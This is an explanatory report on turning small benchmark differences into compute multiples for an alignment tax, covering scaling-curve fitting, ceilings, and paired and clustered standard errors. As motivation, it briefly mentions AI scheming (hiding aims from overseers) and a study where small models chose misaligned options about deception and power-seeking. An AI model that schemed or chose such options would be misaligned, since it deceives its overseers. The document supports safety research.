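# Statistical uncertainty in compute multiples inferred from small benchmark differences

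## What a compute multiple is and how a benchmark gap becomes one

A compute multiple expresses a difference in performance between two ways of training an AI model as a difference in training compute. Suppose a developer changes its training procedure, hoping to make the model safer, and the new model answers slightly fewer test questions correctly than the old one. The multiple is the factor by which the developer would have to increase training compute for the new procedure to match the old score. A multiple of 1 means the change did not affect performance, 2 means the new procedure would need twice the compute, and a value below 1 means the change made the model more capable.

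Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. For language models, engineers usually approximate it as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in training, so training a model of 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage right. Models trained with more compute generally score higher. A scaling curve plots the score against training compute for one training procedure, normally with compute on a logarithmic axis, where each unit is a tenfold increase. The slope of the curve at a given point, s, is the number of percentage points the score rises per tenfold increase in compute.

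Benchmark scores are noisy, so a different set of questions or a training run from a different random start would give a slightly different number. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value over many repetitions of the whole measurement. A 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. Over many repetitions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

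### Who needs the number

In this report, the alignment tax is the capability an AI system loses, at equal training compute, when it is made safer or better aligned with what its developers intend. A developer typically needs to estimate this tax before committing a full-size training run to a change that might make scheming (an AI hiding its aims from its overseers) less likely. To do so, the developer trains small models with the usual procedure, called the baseline recipe, and with the same procedure plus the alignment intervention, called the treated recipe. Researchers call a run that measures the effect of one change an ablation run. The gap is the baseline recipe's benchmark score minus the treated recipe's score at equal compute.

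In an experiment of this kind, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They added synthetic documents in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations to one model's training data, at about 1% of the total. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned option in scenarios about topics such as deception and power-seeking. On scenarios for which the team had generated no training documents, the share of misaligned choices was 40% without the added documents and 6% with them. A developer would have this sort of evidence at this stage, although a small model's choice between two written options is very different from scheming. After further training to follow instructions, the models with the added documents scored 2 to 4 points below the baseline on the average of seven capability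 benchmarks, which the team describes as a minimal safety tax.

Whether a difference of 2 to 4 points on those benchmarks is minimal depends on how much compute it takes to gain that many points, and finding that out requires models of more than one size. It also depends on how much the scores would vary by chance. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, which was too much compute for the team to repeat runs with different random seeds.

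### From points to compute

The simplest measure of the tax is a difference in benchmark points. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a general evaluation suite before safety training minus its score afterwards. This records what happened to one model on one test, but it is hard to compare across models and tests because the data and compute needed to gain a point depend on the starting score. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Beyond Data Filtering* using loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Cutting the loss from 10 to 9, where the model is close to random guessing, takes far less data and compute than cutting it from 3 to 2.

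Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* expresses lost performance as extra compute. It separates performance taxes (capability lost compared with an unaligned baseline) from development taxes (researchers' time, compute, and payments for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the delay between a pretrained model and an aligned one). A benchmark gap bears only on the performance tax, which Leike defines as the percentage of additional inference compute, the compute a model uses when it answers, that the aligned model needs to match the baseline's performance. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but counting only the three extra answers, as in the first example, would give 30%.

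Leike's post also suggests that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who reach a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. Leike thinks a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, since they do not compete for customers. The tax can also be negative, because alignment fine-tuning sometimes raises scores on several benchmarks.

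Measuring the tax in inference compute is sensible for a product that charges per answer. It suits a pretraining decision less well, partly because extra answers help only if something can pick out the better one, and partly because the developer is about to use a training compute budget and wants the tax in the same unit.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, supplied that unit, for the opposite purpose. They wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a calculator or prompting it to reason step by step, and the published results came in points on dozens of unrelated benchmarks. Their common currency is the compute-equivalent gain, which they calculate in four steps:

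1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

All the models should be compute-optimal, meaning that their developers split the compute between model size and data to get the best performance. Otherwise C is more than the baseline needs to reach p, and the ratio is inaccurate.

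Step 3 is difficult because it requires a point on the scaling curve of the unenhanced models, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They relied on published results, which often covered only two or three model sizes. So they looked for cases where a smaller enhanced model beat a larger unenhanced one. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. An unenhanced model would therefore need more than 20 times Toolformer's compute to match it, but one cannot estimate how much more from only two models.

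The same method can put an upper bound on a tax. If a treated model still beats a baseline model that had half as much compute, the multiple is below 2, noise aside. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to know that the tax is not enormous.

Where the data allowed it, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain instead of giving a bound. One technique for training a checker of mathematical solutions raised performance by about 8 points. On the same test, roughly 200 times more pretraining compute raised performance by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If points rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute. They did the same for a software agent that beat an earlier agent by 39 points on a question-answering test, where a tenfold increase in compute between two models added 15 points. That gives 10^(39/15),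 or about 400, times the compute. They call this estimate very uncertain because the curve behind it has only two data points.

Shilov and colleagues applied the same conversion to a safety intervention. Their method confines what a model learns about a hazardous subject to a small set of parameters, which the developer can delete after training. They tested it on a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, with biology standing in for the hazardous subject. To measure the side effects, they trained four baseline models of 34 to 254 million parameters, fitted a curve of loss against compute, and read off how much compute the baseline would have needed to match the treated model. On general knowledge, it would have needed 5% less than the full baseline run (6% elsewhere in the paper). On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which border on biology, it would have needed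 38% less. They also tested two versions of filtering biology out of the training data. To match these models on general knowledge, the baseline would have needed 10% and 15% more compute, because the filtered models used the freed compute to train on more text about other subjects.

A large compute slowdown can be the intended result of a method rather than a tax. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a 7,000-fold slowdown for a model whose training data had been filtered token by token to remove medical text. The filtering was meant to remove medical capability, so the slowdown measures how well it worked. The tax of such a method is the slowdown it causes in subjects it was meant to leave unchanged.

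### The formula

The conversion takes only a few lines of algebra. Over a short stretch of the scaling curve, around the compute C at which both recipes ran, treat the baseline score as a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

score at compute C′ = score at C + s × log10(C′/C)

The treated model, trained with compute C, falls short of the baseline by the gap. To find the baseline run that does equally badly, set the left-hand side equal to the score at C minus the gap. The score at C cancels:

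s × log10(C′/C) = −gap

The baseline could have reached the treated model's score with the smaller compute C′, so the treated recipe has wasted a factor of C/C′. That factor is the compute multiple M, and

log10 M = gap / s, or M = 10^(gap/s)

The division gives the tax in powers of ten of compute, and the exponential turns it into a factor.

This M measures how much smaller a baseline run could have been, but the developer may care more about how much larger the treated run would have to be. The two factors are equal if the recipes' scaling curves are parallel and differ otherwise. Davidson and colleagues point out this ambiguity in their own definition. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) address it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by treating the multiplier as a function of compute and quoting any single value only for a stated amount of compute.

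The table converts a gap of one point at three slopes. The slopes are invented round numbers.

| Slope (points per tenfold compute) | log10 M | Compute multiple M | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.26 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.15 | 54% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 | 90% |

Gaining one point takes 1.25 times the compute on a steep curve and 10 times the compute on a shallow one. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on well-known improvements to language-model training, such as better optimizers and ways of encoding word order, and found that most were each worth less than a factor of 2 in compute in their small models. On a curve with a slope of 3 points per tenfold increase in compute, losing one point would cancel any of those smaller gains.

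The last column holds the compute penalty, the form in which Shilov and colleagues report their results. It is the share of the treated run's compute that bought nothing:

penalty = 1 − 1/M, and M = 1/(1 − penalty)

For small penalties, the percentage and the multiple nearly agree, so a 5% penalty is M = 1.05. The difference grows quickly for larger penalties. A 38% penalty is M = 1.61, 50% is M = 2, and 99% is M = 100. Large multiples are hard to tell apart as percentages, and the 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine would appear as 99.99%. A negative penalty is a multiple below 1, so minus 15% becomes M = 0.87. The penalty is also easy to confuse with the extra compute needed, which is M − 1. A recipe that needs 10% more compute has M = 1.10 and a penalty of 9%.

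The formula makes the result of Tice and colleagues look less settled, because they did not measure a slope and any slope has to be assumed. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a loss of 2 to 4 points means a multiple of 1.6 to 2.5. If it adds only 3 points, the same loss means a multiple of 4.6 to 22. At that slope, even rounding matters. The seven benchmark scores they list for the model with the largest loss average 44.7%, against 49.3% for the baseline. The gap is therefore 4.6 points rather than 4, which raises the multiple from 22 to more than 30. These figures don't show that the tax was large, because a difference of a few points on an average of seven benchmarks, from one run of each recipe, could be partly or wholly chance.

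The formula can also be used in reverse, to convert the tax a developer would tolerate into the gap an experiment would have to detect. For example, if we apply Leike's 10% to training compute, the base-10 logarithm of 1.10 is 0.041, so the gap is 0.41 of a point on a curve with a slope of 10 and 0.12 of a point at a slope of 3. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 0.12 of a point is about one question.

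Both inputs to the division are estimates. The gap is the difference between two noisy scores, and the slope comes from a curve fitted to a handful of models. If a measured loss of one point could reflect a true gap of 0.2 to 2.5 points, and the slope could be anywhere from 1 to 10 (both ranges are again invented), the multiple could be anywhere from 1.05 to more than 300.

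## Fitting the baseline curve and reading its slope

The developer estimates the slope from a ladder, a set of models that share the baseline recipe but used different amounts of training compute. The developer scores each model on the benchmark, plots the scores against compute and fits a curve. Log10 M is the distance along the compute axis, in powers of ten, between the points where the curve reaches the baseline's score and the treated model's score.

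### Training the ladder

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a "ladder" of 16 small models to predict how two much larger models would score on individual benchmarks. The small models had the same architecture and training data mix as the large ones. They came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four amounts of data, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models.

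Estimating a compute multiple from an ablation run is easier, because the ladder only has to reach the compute C of that run. Suppose a developer trains baseline models with C, C/3, C/10, C/30 and C/100. The four smaller runs together use a little less than half as much compute as the run at C, and the ladder covers any multiple up to 100 without extrapolation.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) also call five models "a safe bet" for fitting a scaling law in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected results from 485 published models, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, and checked how well each law predicted the performance of the largest model in its family. Adding models to the fit, even small ones, usually improved the prediction. However, a single unusual run could make the prediction much worse, and they could not reliably identify such runs in advance. They therefore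 recommend training models of more sizes rather than repeating each size with several random seeds.

They also found that fits improve when they include checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) other than the earliest. But developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards the end of a run, which improves the model. A checkpoint saved after C/10 of compute therefore tends to be worse than a finished model trained with C/10. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, reduced the squared error of their extrapolated law by 98% when they let the learning rate decay. If checkpoints make the lower end of the ladder look too weak, the fitted curve will be too steep and the multiple too small.

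Poor tuning has the same effect. Hyperparameters are the settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many settings they tried at each size. With 4 settings no scaling law was visible, with 64 the law was imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to hyperparameters than large ones. The share of randomly chosen settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who cannot do hundreds of runs per size can therefore start the ladder with larger models. Both recipes also need the same amount of tuning, or the difference in tuning will look like a tax.

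### Choosing a formula

For loss, the usual formula is a power law:

L = E + A × C^(−γ)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer spends, and A and γ come from the fit. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part, L − E, by 10^(−γ). Solving for compute gives the multiple directly:

M = [(treated loss − E) / (baseline loss − E)]^(1/γ)

Accuracy requires a differently shaped curve because it cannot fall far below the score from guessing or rise above 100%. It stays near the guessing score for weak models, rises quickly for somewhat better ones, and levels off for strong ones, which have few questions left to get right. The standard choice is the logistic, an S-shaped curve.

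One can fit the logistic directly to accuracy and compute, or go through loss in two steps, as Bhagia and colleagues did. They first fitted a power law that predicts loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. They measured loss in bits per byte, which is higher when a model predicts the text of the correct answer poorly. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from this loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints. Their two-step predictions for the large models were off by about 4 points on average across eight benchmarks, and by less than 2 points on four of them. Predicting accuracy in a single step gave an average error of more than 30 points.

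That comparison is weaker evidence against the single-step fit for a developer who stays inside the ladder, because the target models had about 80 and 200 times the compute of the ladder's largest run. Researchers also disagree about how well single-step fits work in general. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute under controlled conditions.

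The two-step fit is risky when the intervention changes the training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on the finding that models with equal loss have similar capabilities, and they warn that this holds only while the pretraining data stays the same. Tice and colleagues changed that data by adding documents about well-behaved AIs. The developer can still use loss as an intermediate step when fitting the baseline curve, but should then look up the treated model's measured accuracy on that curve, not an accuracy predicted from its loss.

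### The slope of an S-shaped curve

Write the score S as a fraction, let c be the score from guessing, and let x be the base-10 logarithm of compute. The logistic curve is

S = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−k(x − h)))

where h is the point at which the score is halfway between c and 1. The steepness k has a simple meaning. Compare the ground the model has gained above chance, S − c, with the ground it has left, 1 − S. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of the two by e^k. Differentiating the curve gives the slope:

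s = k(S − c)(1 − S) / (1 − c)

Multiplying by 100 turns this into points per tenfold increase in compute. The slope is small when either bracket is small, so the curve is flat near chance and near the ceiling.

To find the multiple without assuming a straight line, one can invert the curve, which means solving it for the compute at each score. With T as the treated score,

log10 M = (1/k) × ln[ (S − c)(1 − T) / ((T − c)(1 − S)) ]

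The next table uses an invented benchmark with four answer options, so c = 0.25, and an invented steepness of k = 1.5. It shows the reduction in compute equivalent to a one-point drop in score at four baseline scores, calculated first by dividing the gap by the slope at the baseline score and then by inverting the curve.

| Baseline score | Slope (points per tenfold compute) | M from the slope | M from the inverted curve |
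|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 62.5% | 28 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 95% | 7.0 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The two methods agree in the middle of the range, where one point corresponds to about 9% more compute. At 99%, the slope method gives too large a multiple because it uses the flat slope at the top, while the curve gets steeper as the score falls. Near chance, the curve flattens as the score falls, so the slope method gives too small a multiple.

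The slope method's error grows quickly with the gap. For a fall from 99% to 95% on the same benchmark, it gives a multiple of about 500, while inverting the curve gives 13. A developer should therefore invert the curve, rather than use M = 10^(gap/s), whenever the curve bends noticeably between the two scores.

### Ceilings and floors

The logistic above levels off at 100%, but on many benchmarks a perfect model would score less than that. If the answer key is wrong for some questions, a model that answers them correctly loses the points. Call the real ceiling u. The slope becomes

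s = k(S − c)(u − S) / (u − c)

Suppose that 3% of the questions on the invented benchmark are mislabelled in this way, so that u = 0.97, and keep k at 1.5. At a score of 95%, the slope is then 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 7.0. A fall from 95% to 94% now corresponds to a compute multiple of 1.9 instead of 1.35, because the baseline had only 2 points left to gain, not the 5 the developer assumed.

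A ladder of small models provides little information about the ceiling because none of them scores near it. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point to their fits, with zero loss and 100% accuracy, to stop the curve from degenerating when the ladder models were too weak for a task. This is sensible for predicting a mid-range score, but for a model that already scores above 90%, it is better to check the questions that the strongest available models all miss, remove those whose answer keys are wrong, and score both recipes again.

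At the other end of the range, near the floor, scores barely change with compute. GSM8K is a benchmark of school-level mathematics problems on which small models score close to zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a standard law fitted to models with up to 10²⁰ operations of training compute predicted a score 13 points too low for a model with 10²³ operations, which scored 25.9%. Including models with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Giving the models hints raised the weak ones' scores above the floor and reduced the error to 3 points or less.

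A gap near the floor is almost useless for estimating a tax. On the invented benchmark, a baseline at 27% and a treated model at 26% give a multiple of 3.0. If chance lowers the treated score by one more point, to 25%, the formula gives no finite multiple.

Some benchmarks don't follow an S-shape. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. A curve that rises and falls reaches the same score at two or more levels of compute, so the multiple is ambiguous. The multiple can't be calculated from a flat curve, because that would mean dividing by a slope of zero.

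The shape of the curve also depended on the set-up. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, gave an irregular curve in one group's experiments and a clean one in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one group's experiments because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A published curve for the same benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for the developer's own ladder, and the developer should plot the baseline scores before choosing a formula.

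Even where the curve is smooth, the logistic is only a convenient approximation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, without assuming a formula for the curve. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 44% better than logistic laws.

### Two readings of the multiple

So far M has measured how much smaller a baseline run could have been. Calculating how much larger the treated run would have to be requires the treated recipe's own curve.

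Suppose that at compute C the treated model scores 2 points below the baseline, and that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the baseline but only 5 to the treated recipe (all invented numbers). The baseline could have matched the treated model with 1/1.6 of the compute, since 10^(2/10) ≈ 1.6. The treated recipe would need 2.5 times the compute to match the baseline, since 10^(2/5) ≈ 2.5. The two factors agree at every scale only if the treated curve is the baseline curve shifted sideways by a fixed distance in log compute. For logistic curves with the same floor and ceiling, that requires the same k, and for power laws the same E and γ.

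Real recipes can differ in slope as well as position. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compared a standard recipe with one that enlarges the model during training. The growing recipe had a better exponent on runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. A further run with eight times as much compute matched the fitted law's prediction, and the growing recipe's compute advantage increased with scale. An alignment intervention's tax could also grow or shrink with scale.

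If a baseline run with compute C′ scores the same as a treated run with compute C, then C/C′ is both the factor by which the treated recipe wasted compute at C and the factor by which it needs more compute to match a baseline run of size C′. The two readings differ only because the developer takes both at the same C, using it as the size of the treated run in one and of the baseline run in the other. If they disagree, the multiple changes with scale.

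When there is a tax, the baseline reading takes less compute and is safer, because its answer lies below C, where the ladder already has models. The treated reading requires treated runs larger than C or an extrapolation. A developer who can train one or two smaller treated models can check whether the curves look parallel by calculating M at each size. Either reading will do if M is roughly constant; otherwise, the developer should say which one they are reporting.

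When the treated model outscores every baseline model, the baseline curve has to be extrapolated to estimate the compute multiple. Davidson and colleagues faced this with Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM language model with further training on scientific papers. On a hard mathematics benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the gain was more than 67-fold. Extending the baseline as a straight line in log compute gave an estimate of 1,700-fold, or 1,200,000-fold when Minerva also took a majority vote over many answers. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high and suspected that the straight-line assumption was to blame.

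### How far to trust the fit

Researchers can easily overstate how precisely they know a fitted curve. For the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models to find out how to divide compute between model size and data. Their answer depended on an exponent for which they gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published figure and fitted the same formula again. They measured the uncertainty with the bootstrap, refitting the curve to 4,000 random samples of 240 runs, each drawn from the reconstructed runs with repeats allowed. The resulting 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, about 50 times as wide as the original. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 runs.

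The narrow interval arose because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting software stop too early. The parameters hardly moved from their starting values in each round of the bootstrap, so the estimates varied little between rounds. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed the wide interval with a more precise reconstruction of the data. It also reproduced the narrow one by starting every refit from the finished fit, which is a common shortcut. Each refit should start from scratch. With a ladder of only five runs, the bootstrap is unreliable because a random draw may contain just two or three different sizes. Leaving out one run at a time and measuring how much M changes is a cruder but more informative check.

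The mistake affected the curve as well as the interval. Suppose a baseline has a loss of 2.00 and an intervention raises it to 2.01. If compute is split optimally between model size and data, the parameters of Besiroglu and colleagues give M = 1.35 and those of Hoffmann and colleagues give M = 1.23. Most of the difference comes from the irreducible loss, which is 1.82 in the first fit and 1.69 in the second.

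The choice of formula also affects the error. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different way of combining model size and data in the power law. It fits several formulas to low-compute runs and uses them to predict 112 high-compute ones. The proposed formula had an average error of 0.60%, 3.9 times smaller than that of the Chinchilla formula. Even an error of 0.60% is 0.012 at a loss of 2.00, which is more than the gap in the example above. Choshen and colleagues put the best error one can typically expect at 4%. In one of the experiments they cite, doubling the training data, and so the compute, improved a model by about 4%.

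Errors of this size would obscure a small tax if the developer compared the treated model's score with a predicted baseline score. Training a baseline model at C avoids this problem. Looking up both measured scores on the fitted curve and dividing one compute value by the other also helps, because if the curve is slightly too high around C, the error shifts both values in the same direction and mostly cancels. However, chance variation in the baseline run at C then fully affects the result.

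Outside the range of the ladder, errors in the fitted parameters do not reliably cancel. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published ladders by the standard method, then searched for other parameter values that fitted the data at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. The true range could be wider, because the search may have missed more extreme fits.

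This ambiguity can reverse a comparison between two recipes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared two placements of normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Placing them before each block of computation was more efficient at every size they trained. The fitted curves crossed at larger scales, putting the other design ahead, when each design had its own irreducible loss, but not when the two shared one. Small runs reveal very little about irreducible loss, so the data could not determine which assumption was right.

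## Error from test questions and sampled answers

The compute multiple also depends on an estimate of the gap between the two models' benchmark scores. Even for two finished models, this estimate varies with the questions in the benchmark. It also varies between runs, because many models generate answers partly at random and can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

### The standard error of a score

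Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an infinite pool of similar questions. The true score is the average that the model would get on the whole pool. If there are n questions, s_i is the score on question i and s̄ is the mean, the standard error is

SE = √[ Σ(s_i − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

When every answer is simply right or wrong, this becomes, for all but the smallest n,

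SE = √[ s̄(1 − s̄) / n ]

A score of 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points. The same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions, has a standard error of 0.39 points.

If the two models answered different questions, or if the developer knows only their total scores, the squared errors add up:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For two models that each score about 70%, the standard error of the difference between their scores, treated as independent, is about 2.05 points on 1,000 questions and 0.55 points on 14,042. If scores rise 3 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a 2.05-point difference corresponds to an almost fivefold difference in compute.

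### Pairing the questions

Normally both models answer the same questions, and the developer can do much better by comparing them question by question. Let d_i be the baseline's score on question i minus the treated model's score. Miller's paired standard error is the ordinary formula applied to these differences:

SE of the gap = √[ Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

With right-or-wrong answers, d_i is zero whenever the models are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements matter. Let b be the share of questions that only the baseline gets right and t the share that only the treated model gets right. The gap is b − t, and its standard error is

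√[ (b + t − (b − t)²) / n ]

Suppose the models disagree on 100 of 1,000 questions, with only the baseline right on 55 and only the treated model right on 45 (invented numbers). The treated model then scores one point lower, with a standard error of 1.0 point, about half the unpaired figure. The 95% interval runs from a one-point gain to a three-point loss, three times the measured loss. With the same gap and rate of disagreement on 14,042 questions, the standard error is 0.27 points and the interval runs from a loss of about 0.5 points to a loss of about 1.5.

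Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If the two models' scores vary equally, pairing reduces the variance of their difference (the square of its standard error) by a share equal to the correlation between the scores, which is 0.76 in this example. Miller illustrates this with a correlation of 0.5 and states a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half. The calculation requires each model's result on each question, so the developer should save those results as well as the totals.

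### Questions that come in groups

All the formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or repeat one problem with small changes. A model that misunderstands the passage is then likely to miss several questions at once. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors:

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) ]

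The sum runs over all pairs of different questions from the same group, counted in both orders. The sum is close to zero if scores within a group are unrelated. If scores within a group always agree, the group provides no more information than a single question. For a paired gap, the developer replaces the scores with the differences d_i.

Miller calculated both versions of the standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

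The effect can be even larger when there are few groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

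The standard error increases by a factor of roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the share of the variation in question scores that lies between groups. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, which makes the standard error 2.8 times as large with ten variants each. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 code repositories, ρ was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of the whole set raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

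A benchmark with very few groups has too little data to estimate ρ. When Qiu used a bootstrap that resampled whole groups, the 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. Widening the intervals using a value of ρ from earlier results worked much better. These figures are for single scores. Grouping should affect a paired gap less if both models do poorly on the same templates, and the clustered formula for differences measures this directly.

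### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the error that comes from the choice of questions, called data noise, from the error that comes from sampling answers, called prediction noise. Let p_i be the model's chance of answering question i correctly. The variance of its score on a randomly chosen question is

variance of p_i across questions + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

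where the first term is the data noise and the second the prediction noise. For the gap between models A and B, the corresponding sum is

variance of (p_A,i − p_B,i) + average of [p_A,i(1 − p_A,i) + p_B,i(1 − p_B,i)]

Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error. If each model answers every question K times and the developer averages the results, the prediction noise falls by a factor of K while the data noise stays the same. Pairing reduces only the data noise, by removing the effect of question difficulty that the two models share. The two methods therefore work best together, as Wang shows for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The table gives the smallest gap that is statistically significant at the 5% level for typical models that solve about half the problems.

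| Comparison | One answer per problem | Many answers, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Wang applied this analysis to more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired gap is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. For models scoring 70% on 1,000 questions, that would be 1.45 points, compared with 1.0 in the worked example. The larger error implies that the models disagree on about 21% of the questions, roughly twice the rate assumed in the example. A developer should count the disagreements instead of assuming a rate.

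Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging repeated answers to each question can reduce the error substantially. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. In that case, averaging 36 answers per problem would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per problem. A baseline and a treated model trained separately from scratch may be less alike, which would leave more data noise.

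Pairing does little to reduce uncertainty when models score near chance on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, as can happen in small ablation runs, because their errors then look nearly independent. Wang did not correct for groups of related questions.

Miller advises against eliminating prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, a model that would otherwise get a true/false question right 60% of the time always gets it right, and one with a 40% chance always gets it wrong. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. This turns the prediction noise into data noise, which averaging repeated answers to the same questions cannot reduce. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this account. Data noise dominated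 at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total was about the same.

Many multiple-choice tests involve no sampling, because the developer compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. All of the error is then data noise, and repeating the same questions gives the same score.

### What repeated answers cannot remove

Sampling more answers per question may reduce the uncertainty in a single score only slightly. Miller calculates that if question difficulty were spread evenly, two answers per question instead of one would cut the variance by a third, and unlimited answers would cut it by two thirds. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the actual limit in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, using 99 recent programming problems that 16 models attempted five times with each of two prompts. For the median model, unlimited repetition would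 reduce the variance by a factor of only 1.34, making the confidence interval 14% narrower, compared with 23% narrower in the best case.

The limit was so low because, on average, a model solved about 80% of the problems either on all five attempts or on none. Repeating attempts helps only on problems that a model sometimes solves. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and expect a higher limit at higher temperatures or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

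This is consistent with Wang, who studied paired gaps. Zhou and colleagues found a data variance of 0.188 and a prediction variance of 0.055 for GPT-4.1. Suppose a baseline and a treated model both had these variances, and their chances of solving each problem had a correlation of 0.95 (an invented figure). Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for either model's score by 12%. For the paired gap, most of the data variance cancels, leaving 0.019, while the prediction variances add up to 0.109. Unlimited repetition would therefore reduce the standard error of the gap by more than 60%, from 3.6 points to 1.4.

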